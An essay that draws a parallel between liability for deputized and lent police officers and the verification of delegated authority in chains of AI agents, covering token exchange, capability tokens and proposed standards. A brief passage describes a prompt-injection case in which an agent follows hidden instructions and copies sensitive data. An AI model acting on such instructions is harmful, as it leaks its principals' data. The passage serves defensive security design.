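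GAO found that the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives let new task-force deputies take part in arrests and searches before they finish their initial training. The FBI gives them six months to finish, while the Drug Enforcement Administration expects them to finish within a year and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives within two. The Marshals Service requires them to finish within 15 days and before they join operations. The agencies pointed out that every deputy has at least a year of police experience and works under a federal supervisor. GAO replied that police experience doesn't teach federal law and that supervisors are busy. Some supervisors in its small sample of eight task forces oversaw as many as 14 deputies.

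The division of responsibility looks worst in discipline. An officer may count as federal in a victim's lawsuit while the city is left to investigate the misconduct. The Inspector General found that the Marshals Service usually left misconduct allegations to the officer's own force, even when the incident happened on a federal operation, and often didn't learn the outcome. Some of its offices took accused officers off operations while others kept using them. Two years later, GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed had guidelines for local managers on deciding such cases.

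The Justice Department accepted all of GAO's recommendations, as it had the Inspector General's (DOJ OIG, 2024). ICE has a worse record of following up on recommendations for the 287(g) programme. NPR's *Little used ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump* (2026) reports that GAO criticised the programme's unclear performance goals in 2009 and again in 2021, and that ICE had still not met the 2021 recommendations by 2025, as the programme began to grow rapidly.

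Criminal prosecution remains possible. GAO describes a deputy on a Marshals Service task force who pleaded guilty to assaulting a handcuffed man and received 22 months in prison. State prosecutions are harder, because a federal officer is generally immune for acts that federal law authorised and that were necessary and proper. A federal court in Georgia dismissed a manslaughter indictment against an FBI task-force deputy on that ground. Even a conviction may not bring the victim any compensation.

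### Illinois tries to replace Bivens

States can create their own rights to sue, though they can't amend section 1983. The Illinois Bivens Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in December 2025, lets people sue anyone who knowingly violates their constitutional rights while carrying out civil immigration enforcement. The act applies whether the defendant used state or federal authority.

Under the act, a claimant must first prove a constitutional violation, because a mask or missing badge isn't grounds for a lawsuit on its own. The court can then consider the fact that the officer hid their face or failed to identify themselves when it sets punitive damages, the extra sum meant to punish. This is less strict than California's approach, which made the missing identification itself an offence. It also does less for a victim who can't discover the officer's name, since they have no defendant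 from whom to seek the larger damages.

The federal government sued to block the act and another Illinois law restricting immigration arrests around courthouses. Bilyk (2026) reports in *Judge* that in August 2026 a federal judge rejected the state's attempt to end the case early. The ruling lets the challenge proceed but doesn't decide whether the act is valid.

Illinois faces two difficulties. The first is intergovernmental immunity, the doctrine that defeated California's badge and mask rules. The Ninth Circuit's reading of it doesn't bind courts in Illinois, but an act aimed at immigration enforcement is an obvious target for a challenge under the doctrine because that work is mostly federal. The second is the federal statute that substitutes the United States for its employees as the defendant in most tort cases. The statute exempts lawsuits over violations of the U.S. Constitution,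 so Illinois can argue that claims based on federal constitutional rights survive. The argument is weaker for claims based on the Illinois constitution.

Even if the act survives, it will apply to few deputies. Illinois already forbids its police from signing 287(g) agreements, so the defendants would mostly be ICE's own officers. The act also covers only civil immigration enforcement, so a similar law in Minnesota or Michigan would not have helped Mohamud, who was arrested for witness tampering, or King, whom officers mistook for a man wanted for a crime.

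## How can an AI agent prove that its authority came down the chain?

On paper, deputization handles delegated authority fairly well. A good deputation document states the source, scope, period and supervisor of the grant.

But outsiders rarely see these documents. When Heather Weyker phoned a Minneapolis officer, the officer had only Weyker's word about whom Weyker was working for.

Software can do better, because each request can include the grant in a form that the recipient's computer checks before acting on the request. Engineers call this authenticated delegation, and they call the record of the grant a delegation credential. The hotel in the conference booking can learn from an agent ID whose software is asking for rooms, and it should also learn from a delegation credential who authorized that software to spend money, and how much.

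### Acting as the user or for the user

Many agents carry no such credential and sign in to websites as their users. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a technical standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. In delegation, by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity and everyone understands that it is acting for someone else.

If the payment sub-agent signed in with the conference company's account, the hotel's records would show the company itself booking $6,500 worth of rooms, and the company would have to prove that it hadn't. If the credential named both the company and the sub-agent, the hotel would at least know that the vendor's software had made the booking.

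For this reason, South wants delegation to replace impersonation, but agents can use many websites only by impersonating their users. An agent that clicks through a site's ordinary pages bypasses the controls the site has built for software.

### How token exchange records the chain

OAuth lets someone connect an app to their calendar without giving the app their password. An authorisation server issues the app a token, a short piece of data, usually digitally signed, that the app presents with each request. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step.

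Suppose the conference company runs an authorisation server that recognises the vendor's agents. The exchange could work like this:

1. The planner contacts the vendor's agent and presents a token that names the company as the party it is acting for.
2. The vendor's agent sends this token to the company's server with a second token that proves its own identity. It asks for permission to book hotels for up to $4,000.
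3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the vendor's agent may act for the company. The planner's token can help here, because it can include a "may_act" entry listing who is allowed to take over.
4. The server issues a new token. The payment sub-agent repeats the exchange and receives a token that it can use only at the hotel.

Decoded, the last token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.conference-company.example",
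  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "sub": "conference-company",
  "scope": "book-rooms max-usd:4000",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travelvendor.example/payment-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travelvendor.example/agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "conference-company.example/planner"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) is the party whose authority the agent is using. The outermost "act" (actor) is the agent making the request, and each "act" nested inside it is an earlier actor, so the planner, which acted first, comes last. The other entries give the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time in seconds since 1970 (here, the start of 5 December 2026) and the scope. Together, the entries include everything a good deputation document would, except the supervisor.

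But Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of "scope" to each service, so "max-usd:4000" has no effect unless the hotel's software can interpret it. The nested "act" entries contain only identities, not the limit each agent received or when its authority ended. If the server had mistakenly issued the last token with a $10,000 limit, the list of identities would be the same, and the hotel couldn't detect the error.

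The standard also requires services to consider only the top-level entries and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". So if the hotel had barred the vendor's main agent after a previous dispute, it couldn't refuse this booking merely because that agent appears in the middle of the chain.

That rule seems reasonable because little evidence supports those names. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, would add separately signed evidence of each earlier step. Without it, the recipient has to trust that the latest issuer copied the chain faithfully. The standard also lets a server leave the actors out and issue an impersonation token.

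Token exchange works best inside one organisation, where everyone trusts the same server. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already runs OAuth in production alongside systems that give each running program its own identity. But the conference booking involves three companies, and the hotel may never have heard of the conference company's server and has no reason to trust what that server signs.

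### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

Token exchange also requires a request to the server for every new grant. Capability tokens avoid this because whoever holds one has the authority it describes and can make a more restricted version for someone else without asking the issuer.

Macaroons, a design from 2014, do this with a function called HMAC. It combines a secret with a piece of text to produce a short code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. Suppose the conference company's bank holds a secret *k* and issues a macaroon for the conference account:

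s₀ = HMAC(k, "conference account")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $10,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "hotels only, at most $4,000")

The planner receives s₁ from the bank, computes s₂, and sends s₂ and the text of all the limits to the vendor's agent. To remove the $4,000 limit, the vendor's agent would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. The agent can add another limit by computing s₃ in the same way. When a payment request arrives, the bank starts from *k*, recomputes the codes, and checks the payment against every limit.

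The hotel can't make this check itself, because it would need *k*, and anyone with *k* can create new macaroons. Like Web Bot Auth, a newer format called Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so the hotel could check a Biscuit token with the conference company's public key but couldn't forge one. Each holder adds a signed block of restrictions, written in a small logic language that can express conditions such as a list of permitted hotels or a deadline.

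Both formats put scope narrowing into practice. If S(n) is the set of actions that the nth grant allows, the rule is

S(n+1) ⊆ S(n).

In the conference booking, S(0) is the planner's authority to spend up to $10,000, and S(1) is the vendor agent's authority to spend up to $4,000 on hotels. The $6,500 booking is in S(0) but not in S(1). The payment sub-agent's authority, S(2), lies within S(1), so the booking can't be in S(2) either.

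The result doesn't depend on the vendor's agent passing on its instructions correctly. If the agent copied the dates but forgot the limit, the limit would still be in the token. If it tried to grant $10,000, the earlier restriction would still apply. A payment sub-agent that deliberately ignored the limit would fail the same check.

A token can't make a vague instruction precise, however. If the company told the planner to spend "around $4,000" on hotels, somebody has to turn that into an exact limit first. South suggests using AI to translate plain-language instructions into precise rules that a computer then enforces. But if the AI mistranslates the limit, the token's signature will still be valid.

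### Two sub-agents, one budget

Scope narrowing compares each grant with the one above it, but not with other grants made from the same budget. Suppose the planner has $10,000 and gives two sub-agents $6,000 each, one for hotels and one for catering. Both grants pass because each is under $10,000, but together the sub-agents can spend $12,000.

The same problem can arise with a single token if its holder uses it twice. Two bookings of $3,900 each fall within a $4,000 limit on individual payments but cost $7,800 in total.

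To enforce the total, someone has to keep a shared counter. It starts at $10,000, and each payment must fit within what remains. If the hotel sub-agent spends $6,000, the counter falls to $4,000 and a $6,000 catering order fails. The counter has to check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both be checked against the full $10,000 and go through.

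The planner could instead split the budget into grants totaling no more than $10,000, say $5,000 each. That is simpler but wasteful, because a $6,000 hotel booking would fail even if catering cost only $1,000. Each grant would still need its own running total.

A counter requires contact with a central system, which capability tokens were supposed to make unnecessary. This hardly matters for money, because card payments go through the card issuer anyway, and a card with a $10,000 limit already works as a counter. There is no obvious equivalent of the card issuer for limits on the total number of customers an agent may email or files it may delete.

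The Agent Identity Protocol, the most developed capability-token design for agents considered here, leaves this gap open. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds the protocol on Biscuit, sets a budget ceiling for each token, and leaves the system that runs the agents to track total spending. In the paper's worked example, the service receiving the token checks only that the stated budget isn't negative, so someone would still have to compare the hotel's price with the limit.

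### What the Agent Identity Protocol's tests show

A token in this protocol begins with a block that names the source of the authority and sets the limits, the expiry time and the maximum number of further grants. Each agent that delegates then adds a signed block with the recipient's name, the narrower limits and the purpose. When the work is done, the last agent can add its own report of the result and the cost.

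Prakash tested the protocol on one computer, using versions written in two programming languages, Rust and Python:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to check a single-step token | 0.049 milliseconds (Rust), 0.189 (Python) |
| Time to check a chain with five delegations | 0.745 milliseconds (Rust), 0.447 (Python) |
| Extra data per delegation | 340–380 bytes |
| Share of total time in a real two-agent task | 0.086% |
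| Attack attempts rejected | 600 of 600 |

The two-agent task, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, took about 2.7 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. Delay is therefore not a good reason to leave out delegation credentials. Checks over the internet would take longer because the recipient may have to fetch a public key from another company's website, but it could store the key for later use.

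The 600 out of 600 result is less impressive than it sounds. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and repeating a scripted attack on the same code adds little information. An ordinary signed token also stopped four of the six kinds, including expired tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the grant. It missed the other two, chains with too many delegations and delegations with a blank purpose, but ordinary tokens have no rules against these. Prakash didn't compare the protocol with a real OAuth system or test an agent that misused authority it really had.

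A month later, in April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised a particular agent's action at the third or fourth step of a chain, and the payment sub-agent is at the third. This is consistent with Prakash's results, because a protocol can work on one computer even if no companies use it with each other.

Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. No widely used token format carries a verifiable chain, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing limits. Prakash's protocol offers a format, but two companies could both adopt it and still disagree about whether permission to "book rooms" covers minibar charges. Otsuka and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations said they had full visibility of how their agents communicate with one another. Without that visibility, an organisation would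 struggle to say what chain a credential should show.

Services also have to ask for the proof. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used connection standard. None required authentication. The protocol has since added support for OAuth, but a server's owner still has to turn it on.

### Withdrawing authority

If the company cancels the conference and revokes the planner's token, the payment sub-agent's token may keep working. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. A system can pass a revocation down the chain, but the standard doesn't require it.

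Capability tokens make this harder. The vendor's agent can create tokens with narrower permissions without contacting anyone, so the company may not know how many exist or who has them. In October 2025, South wrote that revoking authority down such a chain was a largely unsolved problem.

The usual precaution is to make tokens expire quickly. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, though an agent can make many non-refundable bookings in that time. The protocol's code doesn't check lists of revoked keys. Special deputations last far longer than these tokens, and auditors found that some officers had kept working after theirs expired. Software makes this mistake easier to avoid, because a hotel's server can check the expiry time on every request.

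One faster method is the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify others as soon as it withdraws someone's access. It would help only if the hotel received notices from the conference company's system. A large chain might set that up, but a small hotel with thousands of occasional customers probably wouldn't.

South also suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. A token valid for one booking would limit the damage to that booking, even if the revocation arrived late. Someone would have to count the uses, but if the token worked at only one hotel, that hotel could count them.

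Under U.S. agency law, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't automatically end its apparent authority. The company therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to tell the hotel about the cancellation directly.

Revocation gets more complicated when an agent has several sources of authority. Suppose the payment sub-agent also has $20,000 from the vendor to buy rooms in bulk for resale. The company calls off its conference and cancels its $4,000 grant while the sub-agent is still finishing the booking. If the vendor's software treats the two grants as one pool of permission, the sub-agent can pay with the vendor's money instead. The vendor will then own rooms for a cancelled conference, even though every credential the sub-agent used was valid.

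This is a version of the confused deputy problem in computer security, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for the wrong party or purpose. One remedy is to tie each booking to the grant it relies on and forbid the agent from switching to another. Nobody tied Weyker's phone call to a particular grant, so the courts had to work out afterwards whose authority she had used.

Some actions should need both permissions. If the booking uses the company's money and a discount that only the vendor is entitled to, the sub-agent's authority is the overlap of the two grants:

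S(company) ∩ S(vendor).

If a booking needs both grants, withdrawing either one should stop it. If either grant is enough by itself, withdrawing one should stop only the bookings made under it. A system can't apply the right rule unless its designers have recorded which kind of booking it is.

Current standards offer little support for agents that act for more than one party. A token-exchange token has only one top-level "sub" (subject) claim, so an agent acting for two parties would normally need two tokens. South found no popular protocol for agents shared by several people with different permissions, such as an assistant in a team's chat channel.

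### Permitted actions and intended ones

A delegation credential can be valid even when the action taken under it is a mistake, just as the officers who beat James King belonged to a genuine task force but had the wrong man. If the payment sub-agent spends $3,900 on non-refundable rooms for the wrong week, it has stayed within its $4,000 limit and every signature will be valid.

Otsuka and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental gap in identity systems for agents. In their example, an agent reads something that contains hidden malicious instructions, follows them, and copies sensitive data from a database. The agent can correctly prove that it had permission to open the database, but no check in the chain examines why it did so.

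More detailed limits, such as the city, the dates and a refundable rate, would prevent some of these errors. But the company can't foresee every way a booking might go wrong, and a grant that settled every detail would leave the agent with nothing to decide. Agency law applies a test of whether the agent interpreted its instructions reasonably, but token checks include no similar test.

Prakash requires every delegation to state its purpose, which might help an investigator. The protocol rejects a blank entry but doesn't test whether it is true, so "hotel for conference" could accompany any booking.

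An agent can instead ask a person for approval. An OpenID Foundation standard called CIBA lets it pause and send a request to someone's phone. South warns that people who receive too many of these requests will approve them without reading them, and suggests sending them only for unusual or risky actions. Even with that limit, Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the method can keep up with autonomous agents.

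Requiring approval looks worthwhile for the conference booking. A rule that the company must approve any non-refundable purchase over $2,000 would cause few interruptions and give someone a chance to catch both the $6,500 booking and the rooms for the wrong week. But the request would have to reach the company, because the vendor's staff might not know what the company wanted.

### Where the standards stand

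Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standard, aim to fill the gaps in token exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to record actors across different types of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors. Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months unless renewed.

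The versions that Prasad and colleagues propose disclose the whole chain, part of it, or only the current actor. Disclosing more of the chain provides more proof but less privacy. A full chain would help the hotel investigate a disputed booking, but it would also reveal which suppliers the vendor uses and add to the tracking risk that Flanagan describes.

The IETF has also considered starting a group on tracing what agents do. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session in May to set one up. Kühlewind argued that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of an agent's activity, but provide no common way to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting action across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

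AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda described it as a preliminary meeting rather than a working group, barred presentations of draft solutions, and set aside half an hour to discuss what such a group should cover. Kühlewind had circulated a charter in May, in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. It envisaged extending OAuth and ordinary web requests to carry audit information, which would make it easier to match one company's logs with another's after something went wrong.

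Work elsewhere is also at an early stage. Agents can use finished tools from the OpenID Foundation, such as CIBA, but South's 2025 paper for the foundation is an agenda for future work rather than a standard. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and launched an initiative on agent standards the same month. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the concept paper covers topics including authentication, authorisation and protection against malicious instructions, but gives no guidance on how to build any of them.

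For now, the payment sub-agent could prove its authority to the hotel only if the conference company, the vendor and the hotel had agreed on a format beforehand. Large travel companies that deal with each other every day might make that effort, but a company organising a single conference probably wouldn't.

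## Who answers for officers lent to another police force?

Many neighbouring police forces have agreed in advance how to lend each other officers. Under these mutual aid arrangements, a lent officer normally remains a local officer acting under state law, and so can be sued under section 1983, unlike a deputy on a federal task force. But one agency employs the officer and another gives the orders, so when someone is injured, each agency can say the other is responsible.

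### A deployment from request to return

The San Diego Police Department's internal procedure *Mutual Aid* (2022) covers most of what happens when one force helps another. The host is the force that asks for help.

1. The host's chief or duty chief decides that an emergency is, or may soon be, too much for the department. The request goes through the county sheriff, who coordinates mutual aid in the area. It states a mission, the number of officers needed and where they should report.
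2. The host stays in charge. When San Diego is the lender, it usually sends squads of eleven officers and a sergeant, and a San Diego captain stays at the command post as the link between the two forces.
3. All officers follow their own employer's policy on force. If the host gives San Diego's officers a task that would break San Diego's rules, their commanders should refuse it and explain why.
4. If an officer shoots someone, the agency for the place where it happened leads the investigation. Complaints from the public go to the officer's employer.
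5. The lender pays its officers' wages and emergency medical costs, while the host provides food, housing and fuel.
6. Afterwards the captain reports who went, when they arrived and left, any arrests or injuries, the cost and any serious problems. Each force also compiles statistics and gives the other a copy.

Suppose a San Diego officer hits a protester with a baton in a neighbouring city. The neighbouring city's commander sent the officer to that street, but San Diego's policy determines whether the officer was allowed to use the baton, and San Diego investigates the complaint. If the officer had fired a gun instead, the neighbouring city would lead the investigation. The list of contents for the captain's report includes arrests and injuries but not uses of force, so the report might omit the baton blow.

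Some forces keep more control over the officers they lend. Under the Minneapolis Police Department's *Procedures for Requesting or Providing Assistance Under Mutual Aid* (1993), lent officers take orders from a senior officer of their own force, who coordinates with the host's commander. The lending force can also recall them at any time. Like San Diego's duty to refuse unsuitable tasks, this arrangement makes a named person from the lending force answerable for what its officers agreed to do.

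### Does liability follow control?

When one employer lends a worker to another, courts have long used the borrowed-servant rule to decide which is vicariously liable for the worker's wrongs. Roughly, the borrower is liable if it had the right to control the work that caused the harm, and otherwise the usual employer is liable.

It can be hard to tell who controls a lent worker. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), a winch operator lowered a load of oil cases at the wrong moment and injured a longshoreman. Standard Oil employed the operator, but the loading contractor's staff signalled when to raise and lower the loads. The Supreme Court held Standard Oil liable because it regarded the signals as information the operator needed to do the job, not as orders from a new employer. If a lent officer fires tear gas after a radio message from the host force's command post, much the same question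 arises about whether the message was information or an order.

States and police forces can replace this test with a written rule, and their rules differ. Washington State's 1985 *Washington Mutual Aid Peace Officers Powers Act* makes the officer's employer responsible, but liability can shift if the officer acts under another agency's "direction and control", which is close to the borrowed-servant rule, or if the agencies have agreed otherwise in writing.

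A written agreement from 2005 between police forces in King County, which includes Seattle, normally gives command to the host force but leaves each force liable for its own employees, according to the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Review of SPD Mutual Aid Practices* (2024). The agreements around Columbus, Ohio, also leave liability with the employer, according to Matter News' *When police cross the line to nearby towns, where's the oversight?*, although a retired local chief said that the host has full authority over visiting officers.

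Colorado does the opposite. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Request for temporary assignment of police officers or deputy sheriffs* puts lent officers under the direction and control of the chief who asked for them. A companion section, *Liability of requesting jurisdiction*, makes the requesting jurisdiction liable for the officers' negligence and other wrongs under the state's governmental immunity act.

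| Rule | Who directs lent officers? | Who pays for harm they cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington statute | The employer, unless it delegates supervision | The employer, unless another agency controls the officer or a written agreement differs |
| King County agreement | Normally the host | The employer |
| Columbus-area agreements | The host | The employer |
| Colorado statutes | The host | The host, for claims under the state immunity act |

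Colorado's rule gives the host a financial reason to command visiting officers carefully. The King County rule gives the lender a reason to choose and train its officers well, but it also lets the host send them into a badly planned operation at the lender's expense.

Civil rights lawsuits don't fit either rule neatly. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city has not been vicariously liable under section 1983. It is liable only if its own policy, custom or inadequate training caused the violation. A claimant can sue the lent officer, whose employer will often cover the damages, and can sue either city over its own failings. Terrence Dwyer, a professor of legal studies and former state trooper, told Sentinel Colorado that a lending city can be liable for its officers' brutality even while assisting someone else.

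### What Seattle had on file

In 2012 Seattle's police chief signed notices of consent with 201 other Washington agencies. The notices allow those agencies' officers to work in the city but set no terms for how the forces should cooperate. The city's independent inspector general for the police examined ten years of formal requests for help and often couldn't tell whether help had arrived.

| Requests, 2014–2023 | Total | Aid provided | Cancelled | Outcome not recorded |
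|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Seattle | 31 | 12 | 0 | 19 |
| Made to Seattle | 24 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 55 | 24 | 1 | 30 |

The police department also appeared to keep no records of which officers had deployed, what they did, who got hurt or how much it cost. For forces in King County, at least, the 2005 agreement already required the host's incident commander to set up a section to log visiting agencies, personnel and equipment and write a report afterwards.

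The review covers only formal requests made before an event, and leaves out emergencies, task forces and the everyday help that patrol officers give each other. Seattle's dispatch and records systems held some data on that everyday help, but the data was too incomplete and inaccurate to count. The true number of times Seattle lent or borrowed officers is therefore higher than 55, perhaps much higher.

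The review also contains little about how visiting officers used force. The inspector general had planned a full audit since 2019. Stellmacher (2024) reports in *Inspector General Quietly Terminates Audit into Seattle Police Mutual Aid* that the office dropped the audit after meeting two senior police department officials. According to notes from the meeting, a less formal review would examine visiting officers' force reports, but the published review didn't.

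### Seattle's borrowed officers in 2020

Other agencies had some of the missing information. The Urbanist's *Chaos and Banned Weapons* uses their records, obtained through public records requests, to describe the week after 29 May 2020, when Seattle asked for help with protests over the murder of George Floyd. At least 23 agencies responded.

Bellevue police sent to help in Seattle used grenades that scatter rubber pellets, which a joint order barred Seattle police and the Washington State Patrol from using. Seattle's police manual applied only to the department's employees. Allowing visiting officers to use their own weapons may have been one condition of getting help. Stellmacher quotes an internal Seattle email from 2020 saying that visiting SWAT teams would work in the city only if the chief gave them written permission to use their own less-lethal weapons in emergencies.

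Weapons also passed from one force to another. A Seattle SWAT officer took five tear gas rounds from a Kent officer in the street, and it is unclear whether Seattle recorded their use. An investigator who later traced the rounds through Kent's stock could easily have blamed Kent instead of Seattle.

Seattle was formally the host, but visiting officers often couldn't find out what its police wanted them to do. When a Kent officer asked a Seattle sergeant for the plan, the sergeant replied, "I have no idea." King County deputies reported that they had no direct way to reach Seattle's commanders unless their sergeants called Seattle's SWAT team. A week later, deputies from neighbouring Snohomish County ended up answering calls alone in Seattle without Seattle radios, and their commanders stopped sending them.

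This confusion could affect who pays. Snohomish County was outside the King County agreement, so the state statute would decide liability unless another written agreement applied. Under the statute, liability would move to Seattle only if Seattle had directed and controlled the deputies. That would be hard to show for deputies working alone without a Seattle radio. The awkward result is that a host agency is less likely to pay for harm done by visiting officers if it commands them badly.

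The visiting agencies' records listed 547 uses of force:

| Agency | Recorded uses of force |
|---|---|
| Washington State Patrol | 261 |
| King County Sheriff | 119 |
| Bellevue | 69 |
| Port of Seattle | 65 |
| Kent | 25 |
| Tukwila | 6 |
| Redmond | 2 |

The total is probably too low because it leaves out the State Patrol's thousands of pepper balls. The agencies may also have counted differently, so the figures are a poor guide to which force behaved worst.

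The Urbanist found no sign that Seattle's police or its complaints office had investigated any of the 547. According to Stellmacher, the complaints office immediately closed complaints about visiting officers and passed them to other jurisdictions. Some of those agencies may have investigated, but a protester who couldn't tell a Bellevue officer from a Tukwila one would have struggled to follow the complaint.

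Washington's 1985 act requires visiting officers to report to the local police after using their powers, but it exempts the State Patrol, which recorded almost half of the uses of force.

### Denver and the bill from Aurora

Denver had similar problems that summer. The city's independent police monitor found that 18 outside agencies had helped the Denver police without mutual aid agreements, and that some of them used weapons Denver's policy didn't permit. Denver Headlines' *Denver’s Independent Police Monitor weighs in cops’ response to Floyd protests* (2020) reproduces the monitor's summary. More than 50 misconduct investigations were still open that December.

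Denver also failed to keep track of its own officers. It kept no roster of on-duty officers for the first four days, according to The Denver Gazette's *Report critical of Denver police response during George Floyd protests* (2020). Many officers had no body-camera footage, and use-of-force reports often came late. New York's complaints board had to close many protest cases because it couldn't identify the officer. A Denver protester injured by a visiting officer might have had to search the files of 19 forces.

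Zachary Packard's case shows how a victim can get around this problem. On 31 May 2020 police threw a tear gas canister towards peaceful protesters, including Packard, who kicked it away. An officer shot him in the head with a bag of lead pellets, fracturing his skull. The Denver Gazette's *Court rules civil claims against Aurora, police officers for 2020 protests can move forward* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the officer came from the neighbouring city of Aurora. The two sides disagreed over which officer hit Packard, but an Aurora sergeant had told the squad to fire at protesters who kicked canisters.

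Packard won against Denver without having to settle that question. In March 2022 a jury ordered the city to pay twelve protesters about $14 million, including $3 million for Packard. When the trial judge refused Denver a new trial, he appears to have held the city liable for the actions of visiting officers as well as those of its own officers, according to Denver7's *Judge denies Denver’s request for new trial in protest lawsuit*.

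The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, upheld the verdict on 21 April 2026 because Denver had shown deliberate indifference in failing to train its officers, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Packard v. City and County of Denver* (2026). The arguments Colorado Lawyer summarises did not include whether a host city is responsible for visiting officers simply because it commands them, and the ruling gives other host cities little guidance.

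Denver has kept fighting the verdict. On 28 May the Tenth Circuit refused to put its judgment on hold while the city sought Supreme Court review, according to an order filed with *Packard v. City and County of Denver* (2026). Denver then asked the Supreme Court for a stay.

The two cities also disagree about Aurora's costs. Six lawsuits named Aurora. It settled five for $1.42 million, and the sixth was dismissed. Sentinel Colorado reports that legal fees brought the total to $2,667,107. Aurora argues that Colorado's statutes put its officers under the control of Denver's police chief and so require Denver to reimburse it. Denver's former mayor, Michael Hancock, refused, saying the Aurora officers had acted on their own.

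Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora sues Denver for clarity on police brutality claims from 2020 protests* reports that Aurora's complaint also relies on a "longstanding practice and agreement" between the cities. But the monitor found no mutual aid agreements, and Denver's lawyers argued that Aurora had offered only vague claims that one existed.

Denver may have the better case on the wording of the statute. The section that makes a host liable refers to liability under the state's immunity act, while the protesters sued over their federal constitutional rights. But that reading would leave Aurora paying for what its officers did under Denver's command, which is hard to reconcile with the statute's purpose.

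Aurora first went to court in May 2023. That July, its council voted to stop helping Denver with planned civil disturbances until the cities resolve the dispute. Denver has turned to other forces for help. In December 2025, Aurora sued Denver in state court for $2.8 million, according to *Aurora Sues Denver Over $2.8M Protest Aid Lawsuits* (Dupont, 2025).

### Keeping mutual aid and fixing its records

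Cities have good reasons to keep lending officers. A city can't employ enough police year-round to handle its worst day, and a small town may have only a few officers on duty at night. In 1976, the first compact in the Columbus area was meant to give residents better protection in emergencies. Seattle has received requests for help with a natural disaster, and in 2021 it asked for 15 to 20 King County deputies to answer emergency calls during a police officer's funeral.

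Forces can also use mutual aid when it isn't needed. A Matter News article describes three departments arriving in the writer's garden at 3 a.m. over a false noise complaint and finding six girls asleep in a tent. Matter News asked three departments, including Columbus, about the practice, and none of them collected data on mutual aid requests.

David Robinson, a councillor in Worthington, near Columbus, argues that crowd control at protests goes well beyond the agreements' original purpose. In December 2020, Worthington passed a resolution he proposed that requires its police to notify the city manager immediately when they prepare to respond to a protest, inside or outside the city. This gives the elected council a chance to ask questions before officers go, but it doesn't help identify an officer afterwards.

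In both Seattle and Denver, the host force commanded the visiting officers, discipline fell to their employers, and payment depended on later lawsuits or negotiations. This division is partly unavoidable, because a host can send a visiting officer home but can't dismiss them. As a result, the employer needs the host's account of what the officer was told to do, and the host needs the employer's account of which officers came and what they fired. Neither city kept a record that combined the two accounts.

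Seattle's inspector general recommended a form that would do this after every deployment. It would list the units and officers sent, uses of force by officers from Seattle and other forces, injuries, and costs. This is probably the easiest reform. Seattle also had time to prepare it for most of its requests, because all 31 concerned protests and other planned events. San Diego generally requires a separate contract when it needs outside officers for a planned event such as a concert, so the forces have to discuss terms before anyone arrives.

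Denver's police say they now attach identification and body cameras to officers' protective equipment. Washington could also end the State Patrol's exemption from reporting, since the host needs to know about the Patrol's uses of force as much as any other agency's.

Rules on the use of force are harder to agree on. Denver's monitor recommended that visiting officers follow Denver's use-of-force policy and use only weapons Denver had approved. Police chief Paul Pazen accepted the monitor's other recommendations but objected to this one, according to Westword's *Police Chief Agrees With All but One Oversight Report Recommendation*. The proposal would clash with procedures like San Diego's, which require lent officers to obey their own employer. Seattle's inspector general wanted the city's officers to follow Seattle policy wherever they went.

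The two approaches are compatible if the stricter rule always applies. A visiting officer could then use a weapon only if both forces allowed it, and nobody would have to learn a new technique just before deployment. Lending forces can already add their own limits. In 2021 Seattle agreed to two requests on the condition that it would recall its officers if the host used tear gas.

An agreement could also settle in advance who pays if someone gets hurt. The host could pay the injured person first, then recover the money from the lender if the officer had disobeyed orders or broken the lender's rules. The cities might still spend years arguing over the bill, as Denver and Aurora have, but the injured person would not have to wait.

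## Can anyone establish afterwards which AI agent caused the harm?

After the 2020 protests, Seattle and Denver had no joint record of what the host force had ordered and what the visiting officers had done. The conference booking could also leave no joint record, because the company has the planner's messages, the vendor has its agents' logs, and the hotel has a reservation for $6,500. A credential checked before the booking shows what the payment sub-agent had permission to do, but an investigator also needs to know what each agent received and did. Even with that information, it may be unclear whose mistake caused the harm.

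### What a joint record needs to hold

| Part of the record | In the conference booking |
|---|---|
| Instructions, as the agent received them | The message to the payment sub-agent, with or without the $4,000 limit |
| Grant | The delegation credential it held |
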